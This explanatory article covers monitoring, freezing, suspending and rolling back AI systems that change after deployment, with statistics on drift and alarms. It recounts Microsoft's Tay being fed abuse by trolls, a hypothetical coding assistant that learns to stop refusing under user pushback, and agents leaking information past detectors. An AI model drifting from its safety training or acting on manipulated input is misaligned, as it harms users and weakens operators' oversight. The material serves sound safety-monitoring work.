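# Freezing and revalidating AI systems that change after deployment

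## What is an adaptive AI system, and what does freezing it mean?

Freezing an AI system means halting its changes, or its service, after deployment. Developers and operators usually do this because monitoring has found a problem. Deployed systems often change, since they may keep learning from their users or their developers may keep replacing them. Even an unchanged system can start to fail when the world around it changes. Before a frozen system returns to normal use, somebody has to revalidate it, which means testing it again to establish whether the earlier conclusion about its safety or performance still holds.

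For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual sequence is simple. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes it, the developer trains the model, fixes its weights, evaluates it and then deploys it. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that determine its answers. Once the developer has fixed them, no conversation with a user alters them. The developer may well collect feedback and train a successor on it, but that happens separately, and the successor goes through the same steps before it replaces the old model. (The essay's name for the second step is "freeze", which is not the same thing as freezing a system already in use.)

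The essay then describes CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning after release. Each time a programmer accepts or corrects one of its suggestions, its weights change slightly. After six months the weights differ from those the evaluators tested, so the test results are for a model that nobody uses any more.

This version of CodeBot is an adaptive system because its behaviour changes after release as it learns from use. The term also covers a system that its developer frequently updates from data gathered in use. In a locked system, the learned parameters (the weights, in a neural network) stay fixed between deliberate version changes. Both labels can fit the same product. For example, a chatbot with fixed weights and a growing store of notes about its user has a locked model, but the service as a whole is adaptive. A complaint that "the AI changed" is therefore of little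 use until someone establishes which part changed.

### Where the change sits

Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed 26 people who build, audit or study AI systems, and sorted the causes of change into accidents, updates and changes by design. That sorting goes largely by what the developer intended. Anyone who has to stop a change also needs to know where it sits, and there are five places to look:

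1. The weights may update from live use, as CodeBot's do with each correction.
2. The developer may retrain the model often and swap in the new version, as the company behind the code editor Cursor does.
3. The system may store memories or skills outside the weights: Claude's memory, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, is a separate database of chat information that the model can consult.
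4. Someone may change the instructions, tools, filters or routing around the model; Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, hands cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Last Week in AI (2026), and a new routing rule would change the answers without touching any weights.
5. The model may stay fixed while conditions change: at the grocery delivery service Instacart, as Brecker and colleagues recount, the accuracy of a model that suggested replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic upset people's shopping habits.

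These categories overlap. An agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps) that revises its own instructions is also storing a memory. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts this as learning from use. Similarly, when a model nears the limit of the text it can take in, it writes itself a summary to continue from. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, treats those summaries as functionally the same as stored memories.

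A problem is much harder to repair if it is in the model's weights than if it is elsewhere in the system. An engineer can delete a harmful document that a chatbot retrieves, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from the weights.

### Do frontier models learn from their users?

Updating the weights of the most capable general-purpose models from live use still appears to be a research topic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for these models, and guessed that it was still fairly far off. Other accounts agree. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states that no frontier model has the capability. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh complains that the laboratories are throwing away their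 most valuable data.

The nearest thing to a counter-example is Grok 4.20, which Elon Musk's company xAI released as a public beta on 17 February 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week from real-world usage. Basenor is a vendor's blog, though, and its other post, *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, only infers the learning from Musk's promise of weekly improvements and gives rapid fine-tuning (short bursts of further training) as another possible explanation. Weekly updates with release notes look more like frequent replacement than like a model whose weights change while people use it. Grok would still count as an adaptive system if the updates do draw on usage.

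As of October 2026, no major developer appears to serve a general-purpose model whose weights update continuously from its users. This is somewhat uncertain, because the evidence comes mostly from commentators and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that developers disclose little about how often they update their models.

There are technical reasons not to let a deployed model keep learning. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Transformer suggests that with enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its initial training. Customers also like a product that works the same from day to day. "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust," Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect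 at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

Researchers are still working on continual learning. Google's Nested Learning lets some parts of a network update quickly while the deep layers stay mostly fixed. Google has built a prototype, Hope, this way, but Goodhart thinks the results leave the forgetting problem unsolved. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service for deployed agents, which would adapt from their own accumulated experience. Such updates may not be necessary. Dwarkesh describes the optimists' argument that a model with a long enough context window could keep six months of on-the-job experience in context, with no change to its weights.

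### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or in the system's own behaviour. The first two can make a model perform worse even if the model itself has not changed.

Input drift changes the mix of inputs *x* that the system receives, but not the correct output *y* for a given input. The distribution P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Concept drift changes the correct output for the same input, and so changes P(*y*|*x*).

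Suppose a grocery service uses a fixed model to suggest replacements for sold-out products. The model gets 95% of everyday orders right but only 60% of party orders. At launch, 90% of orders are everyday ones and the rest are for parties, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. In December, half the orders are for parties. This input drift lowers accuracy to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%, even though neither the model nor customers' tastes have changed.

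Now suppose that the mix stays at 90 to 10, but everyday customers stop wanting the cheap brand that the model usually suggests, and the model gets only 70% of their orders right. This change in what customers want is concept drift, and it lowers accuracy to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 69%. An engineer who watched only the incoming orders would spot the December problem but miss this one, because detecting it requires knowing which suggestions customers accepted.

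Real cases are harder to classify. Instacart's customers may have ordered different things in March 2020, or wanted different replacements, or both, and we can't tell which from an accuracy figure alone. The case of the property company Zillow looks closer to concept drift. The market changed, so the same house now had a different right price, but nobody had adjusted Zillow's house-buying algorithm, and it overestimated what houses were worth. Brecker and colleagues put the loss at $304 million and note that people detected the drift late.

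A system that learns can also drift in its behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a scenario about a hypothetical system called CodeBot. Users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it will refuse less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

### Four kinds of freeze

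Under a learning freeze, the system keeps serving users but stops updating its weights or memory. It keeps everything it has already learned, including anything harmful. For example, a CodeBot that has learned to give in to pushback will continue to do so.

A release freeze keeps the current version running and stops new versions from going into service. This makes sense when the suspected fault is in the next version. If the fault is in the current version, a release freeze leaves it in place and delays the repair.

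Suspension means that all or part of the system stops serving some or all users. This protects those users from its outputs, but they lose the service unless a fallback, such as an older model, a simple rule or a person, takes over. The system's weights, memory and code can remain unchanged.

In a rollback, the operator replaces the running version with an earlier one, which is possible only if someone kept a copy. This removes all later changes, including improvements, and brings back any faults the earlier version had.

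Suspension works against harmful outputs wherever the change sits. The other three depend on it:

| Source of the change | Learning freeze | Release freeze | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights updated from live use | Stops further change, keeps what the model has learned | No effect | Removes the learning, if a copy from before it exists |
| Frequent retraining and replacement | Does not stop the next version | Stops further change, keeps the current version | Brings back an earlier version |
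| Stored memory or skills | Stops new entries, keeps old ones | No effect | Works only if someone restores the old memory too |
| Instructions, tools, filters or routing | No effect | Works only if the freeze covers them | Works only if someone restores the old settings |
| New conditions around a fixed model | No effect | Delays a retrained model | Seldom helps, since the conditions are still new |

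Instacart's problem belongs in the bottom row. The company had to change its training practices quickly, and a release freeze would have kept the model with 61% accuracy in use.

Withholding an unreleased model is a different act. *AI #188*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI pulled the planned GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as intended. Existing models kept running, as they would in a release freeze, but OpenAI still released another new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time. No users lost a service they depended on, so no fallback was needed.

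### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, on Twitter. Engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and they meant it to pick up more language from the people who talked to it. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), published the day after the release, quoted Microsoft's advertising claim that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and reported that the bot apparently had no filter on specific terms.

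IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that a few hours after Tay's launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Within 16 hours of its release, Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and a troubling share of the tweets were abusive. Microsoft suspended the account.

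Tay took material from its users in two ways. Its "repeat after me" function let anyone dictate a post word for word. According to IEEE Spectrum, it also absorbed some of the abuse and repeated it unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler.

How much Tay learned is open to dispute. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, attributes the offensive tweets to Tay's repeat function. It quotes the news site The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words. The post reasonably describes the Gervais reply as a weak example of learning, since one odd sentence can't show whether Tay got the idea from trolls that day or from the public data it started with.

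On either view, stopping Tay's learning would not have been enough. Copying a user's words on command requires no update to the weights, so the trolls could have kept dictating posts, and any abuse Tay had already absorbed would have stayed. A release freeze would have left the same Tay tweeting. A rollback to the launch version would have removed the absorbed language but kept the repeat function, so the same people could have started over. Of the four measures, only suspension dealt with both the repeat function and any absorbed abuse.

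In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious use. But the suspended bot still worked, and on 30 March Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, before it went offline again. Some months later Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which was designed to shut down conversations about politics and religion.

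## When is an alert strong enough to justify a freeze?

Whether an alert justifies a freeze depends on how likely it is to reflect a real fault, how much harm that fault would do while people investigate, and what would be lost by stopping the service. Tay's failure was obvious without statistics, but most alerts are much less clear. The mix of incoming requests changes, a filter flags more replies than usual, or a few users complain, and someone has to decide whether to stop a service that is probably fine.

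### What each signal misses

Input statistics are the easiest signal to monitor. An operator records what normal inputs look like and compares new ones with that baseline, which can be done immediately because nobody has to know the right answers. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals could record a baseline when they accept a model and re-evaluate the model if the images start to differ from it. But input statistics can't detect concept drift, and many of the changes they do show are harmless.

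Output classifiers are automatic filters that score what the system produces. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers layer them. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers re-examine what those flag, and periodic log reviews look for failures that the real-time filters miss. A classifier mostly finds the kinds of faults its builders anticipated, and it may miss a confident wrong answer about a tax deadline because it looks much like a right one. Some classifiers also can't run at a low alarm rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor gives its highest score to 3% of harmless traffic, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%.

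Correct answers measure performance directly, but they often arrive late or never. The radiology societies suggest using the radiologist's final report as a stand-in, but a radiologist who has seen the AI's suggestion may lean towards it and make the AI look better than it is. Another option is to combine a few human labels with the judgments of a second model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that this shortened the average time to an alarm for a question-answering model.

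An agent's tool-use logs record which files it opened and which commands it ran, so they can reveal actions that its final message leaves out. They won't show harm done purely in words, and they may cover only part of the agent's activity. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of one incident can be scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and applications built on the model, so no single organisation sees them all.

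Reports from users and staff fill some of these gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Staff may also sense a problem before any metric changes, as some testers did before OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025. Reports are least useful when users like the fault. For example, few people would complain that CodeBot, the hypothetical assistant, was refusing less and less.

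Operators would like an easily measured signal that warns them before accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a sensible standard for an early warning: it must trigger before the accuracy alarm in the same conversation, keep its false-alarm rate at the level its designers set, and do both across different models.

### A shift in the data is not a loss of performance

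*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring should consist of formal tests with known error rates. It cites a review that found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Its main proposal is to use separate hypothesis tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance.

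The first test compares the distribution of the data before deployment, *p*₀, with the distribution afterwards, *p*₁. Its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

H₀: *p*₀ = *p*₁

The second test compares a performance score such as accuracy, *M*, at the same two times. Its null hypothesis is that any loss is within a tolerance τ, which someone has to choose according to what counts as a meaningful drop in that application:

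H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ

In the grocery service example, December's party orders changed the inputs and lowered the model's accuracy by 14 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points and enough data, both tests should reject. If the model had handled party orders as well as everyday ones, the inputs would have shifted just as much but accuracy would have stayed the same. Only the first test should then reject, and there would be no reason to stop the service. For the change in everyday customers' tastes, only the second test should reject if the first test uses only inputs.

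A test can fail to reject even when the system has got worse. Suppose accuracy has fallen by eight points, but the team has only 100 labelled orders. The measured accuracy then has a standard error of nearly four points, and the second test will usually miss the loss. Averages can also hide a failure. If party orders made up a tenth of the total and accuracy on them fell from 60% to 30%, overall accuracy would drop by only three points, which is within the tolerance. Dolin and colleagues therefore also want tests to find subgroups where errors concentrate.

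They would run the data test first and the performance test only if the data have changed. This is reasonable for their subject, predictive models in medicine, which explicitly excludes language models. It suits adaptive systems poorly, because an adaptive model can get worse while its inputs stay the same. The performance test therefore needs its own schedule.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can correctly detect a change that could not have harmed patients. The researchers altered the internal values of two chest X-ray classifiers, but only in directions that do not affect the final layer's output. All 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor that tracked the internal values raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

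They then distorted the images themselves under 30 conditions, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Yet the size of the internal signal predicted the damage to the classifiers' probability estimates no better than a simple average did, while three signals based on the outputs did predict it. The internal signal was best at predicting losses in how well the classifiers ranked patients, so no signal was best for every kind of damage. The distortions were artificial, and both classifiers had missed the quality standard that the team set in advance, although two better classifiers gave the same result for the harmless changes.

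Badea and colleagues conclude that an alarm about internal representations may justify investigating the scanner or the data pipeline, while an alarm tied to harm supports human review, recalibration or rollback. This seems right, and it applies beyond radiology. An alarm based only on inputs is usually a reason to collect labels.

### The CUSUM detector

The tests above compare two batches of data. A running service also needs a detector that updates after every output and raises an alarm soon after a change. The standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score:

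*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*p*₁(*x*ₙ)/*p*₀(*x*ₙ)])

Here *x*ₙ is the latest output, *p*₀ gives its probability when the system is healthy, and *p*₁ gives its probability under the fault. The score starts at zero. It rises when an output is more likely under the fault and falls when an output is more likely in a healthy system. The score never goes below zero, so a long healthy period can't push it down and delay the next alarm. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

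Suppose that 1% of outputs are bad in normal service and the operator wants to know if that rises to 2%. Each bad output adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693 to the score. Each good one adds ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102, so it takes about 68 good outputs to cancel one bad one. At the healthy rate the score tends to fall and stays near zero. At 2% it rises by about 0.0039 per output on average:

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.00391

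This average gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the two situations apart using the data. Dividing *h* by it gives the approximate delay before detection. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^*h* on the average run before a false alarm.

| Threshold *h* | Average run before a false alarm | Outputs needed to detect the rise | Bad outputs by then |
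|---|---|---|---|
| ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21 | At least 10,000 | About 2,350 | About 47 |
| ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.82 | At least 1,000,000 | About 3,530 | About 71 |

A guarantee a hundred times stronger makes detection only about 50% slower. The size of the change affects detection speed more. A detector built for a jump from 1% to 5% would need about 220 outputs at the lower threshold.

The bound is very loose in this example. A direct calculation puts the true average run at the lower threshold in the millions of outputs, so a team that simulates its detector on healthy data could probably set its threshold lower and get a faster alarm. Individual runs can also be much shorter than the average, because the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* explains. If the average run really were 10,000 outputs,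 there would be nearly a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000.

*KAISEN* (2026) tested different CUSUM thresholds on models that predict clinical risk, with 48 simulated runs per threshold. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the detector caught the change in 38 runs instead of 41, and the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring windows. The higher threshold looks worthwhile if an alarm suspends a service, but less clearly so if an alarm only prompts someone to investigate.

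All these delays count outputs that someone has checked. If staff check one output in a hundred, 2,350 checked outputs means 235,000 served.

### When outputs are not independent

The calculation assumes that outputs are independent, given the rate of bad ones, but they often aren't. Twenty replies in one conversation share the same context. A harmful document can spoil every answer that draws on it, and a prompt that spreads on social media can produce thousands of similar requests in an afternoon. In an adaptive system, outputs may also change the model that produces later ones.

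A control chart can raise far too many alarms when each reading depends on earlier ones. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that measured temperatures in its production process. With independent readings, a standard control chart should give one false alarm about every 370 samples, or 12.3 hours of production. The factory's readings were not independent, and the charts would have stopped the process far more often than its existing rules did.

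*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for calls in which an AI agent leaks information, set to flag 5% of harmless calls. It flagged at least one call in 59% of harmless episodes. If flags were independent, that figure would have been about 69%, but they clustered in the same episodes. An operator who intends to halt whole episodes therefore has to measure false alarms per episode, not per call.

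Versions of CUSUM for dependent data replace *p*₀ and *p*₁ with probabilities that take account of everything observed so far. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this formulation for conversations with language models, but the probabilities are hard to estimate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) offers a trigger that requires only a ceiling on the chance of a bad event at each task, whatever happened before. With that ceiling, the operator can cap the probability of any false alarm over the whole deployment. The guarantee fails if the ceiling is too low.

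### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a system has a fault on 0.1% of days. Its monitor catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. Over 100,000 days, the monitor will catch 90 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 healthy days. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, will be real.

This base-rate problem can be much worse in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. In the test of the leak detector, 24% of flagged calls were real leaks. Such a figure does not carry over to a live service, because the share of true alerts depends on how common faults are, and faults are usually far more common in test sets than in real traffic.

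An alert from the monitor above multiplies the odds of a fault by 90, because an alert is 90 times as likely on a faulty day as on a healthy one. If a second monitor of the same quality also raises an alert, and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, the probability of a fault rises from 8% to about 89%. Two monitors that read the same inputs tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. A jump in user complaints alongside a classifier alert is probably better evidence than two classifier alerts.

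### Suspending while someone investigates

An alert that is 8% likely to be real can still justify a suspension. Let *p* be the probability of a fault given the alert, *H* the expected harm per hour if there is a fault and the system keeps running, and *C* the cost per hour of suspending it. Over an investigation lasting *t* hours, leaving the system on has an expected cost of *p* × *H* × *t*, and suspending it costs *C* × *t*. The *t* cancels, which leaves a simple rule:

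Suspend if *p* × *H* > *C*

With *p* at about 0.083, suspension is worthwhile when the fault would do more than about 12 times as much harm per hour as the suspension costs. If suspending a shopping assistant costs $2,000 an hour, the break-even point is about $24,000 of harm an hour. If the fault would do $30,000 of harm an hour, the expected loss from waiting is about $2,480 an hour, and the operator should suspend the assistant. At $20,000 of harm an hour, the expected loss falls to about $1,650, and the operator should investigate with the assistant running.

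The probability changes as the investigation continues. If the first hour of checks raises it to 50%, the harm needs to be only twice the cost to justify suspension. *H* should include only harm that the suspension would prevent, and *C* should include the mistakes of whatever fallback takes over. For a system that warns nurses about sepsis, *C* may include missed cases, which would make suspension much harder to justify. The calculation should also include any one-off cost of stopping and restarting, which matters most for short suspensions.

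The same rule applies to milder measures. A learning freeze usually causes little disruption, so even a weak alert may justify one if the harm would come from further learning.

The biggest practical difficulty is estimating *H* and *C*. The operator knows its own lost revenue quite precisely but often has only a vague idea of the harm to users, who take no part in the decision. This is likely to bias the decision towards keeping the system on. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an alternative for teams that can't put numbers on the harm from their errors. They set a limit on false alarms, then choose the threshold that catches the most real faults within it. This is easier to apply, but choosing the limit still requires judging how bad false alarms are compared with missed faults.

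### Alert fatigue and automatic triggers

If eleven alerts in twelve are false, people stop taking them seriously. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers of public health data who received thousands of alerts a day abandoned them and went back to inspecting the data by hand. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether a day with few alerts meant that nothing unusual was happening or that the alerting system was badly calibrated.

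Sending more alerts to people can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard on a coding agent that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second guard's reviewer will probably start approving everything, even though that guard appears more careful. In the paper's model of a reviewer who tires, it is safest to refer fewer than all actions. This result comes from a model, not a study of real reviewers, so it gives no usable number for how many alerts a person can handle.

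Human reviewers are also slow. Tay posted about a hundred tweets a minute, more than any reviewer could have read. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. Participants in the institute's workshops also complained that it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

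The cost rule gives a partial answer. It applies to the minutes before a person can look at the alert as well as to the investigation afterwards. If *p* × *H* exceeds *C* based on the alert alone, waiting for a person only adds harm, so software should suspend the system and a person should then decide whether it stays down. Otherwise, the alert should go first to a person, who can raise or lower *p* using evidence that the monitor lacks. Automatic triggers make more sense when harm happens quickly and when suspension causes little disruption. If a trigger often stops a valuable service unnecessarily, somebody will be tempted to turn it off.

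### Rare and severe harms

The CUSUM example needed about 47 bad outputs to detect a doubling, and that number hardly changes when the harm is rarer. If the rate doubled from one in ten million to one in five million, the detector would need about 240 million outputs, nearly 50 of them bad. A detector that needs this many bad outputs may be tolerable for rude replies, but it is useless if each bad output is a death.

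Operators often start without a usable rate of severe harm. If a million independent outputs have produced no severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence. Until the first case occurs, an operator can't distinguish a safe system from one that causes severe harm every few weeks.

For these harms it makes more sense to calculate the break-even probability first, then ask whether anyone can confidently put the chance of a fault below it. Under the cost rule, suspension is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*, so if suspending costs $2,000 an hour and the fault could do $20 million of harm an hour, the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000. After a credible warning, often nobody can confidently say the chance is lower than that. But the same reasoning justifies suspension after almost any alert, however weak. The best remedy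 is to make suspension cheaper by switching off only the dangerous function. It also helps to name in advance the single events that will trigger suspension, such as an agent obtaining a password it was not supposed to have.

Near misses would supply more data. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

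### Setting and resetting thresholds

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations write down how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and record how many occur. Organisations should recalibrate thresholds and baselines on a fixed schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and also after a model update, a change to a safety filter or a large shift in the data. They should log each recalibration and check that it worked. They should also set a target for the average time to detect an incident, in proportion to the risk, and plan a response, such as an external audit, in case they miss it.

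To limit alert fatigue, the guidelines allow operators to rank alerts, merge duplicates and suppress noise. But the suppression rules must be auditable and must never hide new types of anomaly or alerts in high-severity categories. High-severity alerts should go to structured human review, with user reports as a further layer.

These proposals are sensible but untested, and they leave the numbers to each organisation. False negatives are especially hard to record because the monitor did not flag them. An operator has to find them by checking a random sample of unflagged outputs or by planting known faults to see whether the monitor flags them. Planted faults also settle the public health reviewers' concern about whether a day without alerts means that nothing is wrong.

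Recalibrating the monitor can hide gradual deterioration in an adaptive system. Suppose that the rate of bad outputs rises by a tenth every month, and that each month the team resets the healthy rate *p*₀ to the latest figure. Each monthly comparison will show only a small change, so the monitor may never raise an alarm, even though the rate will have risen from 1% to about 3.1% after a year. The team can avoid this by also comparing the current rate with that of the version that passed the original tests, and keeping that baseline fixed.

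## What can be switched off, and how quickly?

An operator who decides to act on an alert rarely has to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort the restrictions available to a frontier AI developer into five groups, which run roughly from mildest to most severe:

| What the developer restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
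| Users | Block particular people or groups, or serve only an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the context window, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, limit what an agent can do on its own |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer a narrower model, cut off tools such as web browsing |
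| Everything (shutdown) | Withdraw the model from the market, cut the power, destroy the model, bar its return until an independent review approves it |

Most of the measures listed above shutdown are partial suspensions, and the right one depends on the source of the harm. A ban works against a handful of abusers but does nothing about a model that misleads ordinary users. A rate limit slows a disinformation campaign, which needs thousands of outputs, but hardly hinders someone who wants a single pathogen design, so an output filter suits that case better. Their order is only a rough guide to severity, since cutting off one hospital can do more damage than filtering one topic for everybody.

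A list of pre-approved customers lets a developer restrict almost everyone without cutting off those who most need the service. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Somebody then uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In another case, the company withdraws its model from approved customers too, because attackers could break into their accounts and keep using it.

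Developers can combine these measures. In January 2026, after a scandal over explicit images of real people, xAI blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing. The block applied to everyone, and xAI also limited image creation and editing through that account to paying subscribers, who are easier to hold accountable (ForkLog, 2026). heise online's *xAI and X respond to Grok criticism* adds that xAI and X announced geo-blocking for countries that prohibit such images.

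Shutdown may also have to cover earlier versions if nobody knows whether they share the fault. Destroying the model is a poor first response because investigators may need it to find out what went wrong.

### What cloud vendors offer

Much of this toolkit is now in commercial use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the controls that Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI offer for deployed models. All four can restrict access by customer, cap usage, filter outputs and control which tools an agent may call. Rate limits are especially easy to tighten because the vendors already use them for billing and capacity. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute and its Tier 4 allows 4,000, so moving a customer to another tier changes how much that customer can use the model and requires no new software.

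Who can tighten a vendor's filters quickly depends on how they work. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, so it can act without waiting for its customers. OpenAI's Moderation API is a separate service that a customer's software has to call, and customers who rely on it have to change that software to block more. Amazon and Google let customers set thresholds for different categories of harm.

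The vendors have only partially built the off-switch that Ansari defines. It has four parts: slowing access after a concern, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. Anthropic documents an escalation from slowing a customer's access to suspending and then terminating it, while OpenAI documents advance notice before it retires a model. A notice period is reasonable for an old product because it gives customers time to move, but it is no use in an emergency. Ansari describes no vendor procedure for closing a platform.

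Even so, Ansari rates the off-switch as "currently deployable" because the rating requires only that the underlying technology is in production. It does not measure how quickly a stop takes effect or whether the vendor has practised one.

### Engineering a fast stop

How quickly a team can stop a system depends mostly on what engineers set up before an alert. They need to know exactly what is running, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before each conversation) and everything else around the weights. If the team gives each combination a version label and keeps a copy, "go back to Tuesday's version" is a precise instruction. An engineer working from labels that cover only the weights can restore the old model and leave the faulty prompt in place.

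Many organisations can't do this yet. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) uses a Microsoft scale from level 0 to level 4. At level 0, staff run releases by hand with scripts and nobody tracks how the model performs. Automatic releases with full traceability appear only at level 3.

A feature flag can turn off a single function more quickly than a rollback can. The flag is a setting that the running program checks before it uses the function, so an operator can turn off web browsing, for example, without installing new code. The flag has to exist already, so somebody must have guessed which functions might need switching off.

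Going back to an earlier model takes longer if the old version is only in storage, because servers must load its weights first. Keeping a second copy running makes the switch much faster but uses expensive hardware. A sensible compromise would be to keep the old version running on a few servers for critical customers and load it onto more when needed. The old version must also work with whatever the new one has written to memory. Restoring only some parts of a system can make a failure worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

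Engineers can also limit how many people encounter a fault. Ansari describes a release cycle in which engineers check the new version, run it in isolation, test it in a shadow run, release it only if it passes a gate, and roll it back if it fails later. In a shadow run, the new version receives live inputs but its outputs take no effect. This can reveal crashes, slow responses and changed answers, but not how users react, because they never see the answers. A shadow run is even less realistic for an agent, because engineers have to invent replies to emails the agent never sent.

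A canary release exposes a small share of real users to a new version. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, 1% of them badly, and the new version doubles that error rate. If complaints take a day to reveal the fault, a full release produces about 10,000 extra bad answers, while a canary release to 1% of traffic produces about 100.

The advantage mostly disappears if software checks every answer and the operator waits for a statistical alarm. The CUSUM detector described earlier needed about 2,350 outputs to detect this doubling. A full release produces that many in under four minutes and the canary in about five and a half hours, but roughly 47 are bad in both cases. Canary releases therefore help most with faults that take hours or days to show, however much traffic there is.

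They also provide a control group. The old and new versions serve similar users on the same day, so if only the new one performs badly, a rollback should help. If both get worse, the cause is probably a change in the outside world, and a rollback probably won't help. The comparison is less reliable when both versions share a memory store, because the old version may read what the new one has written.

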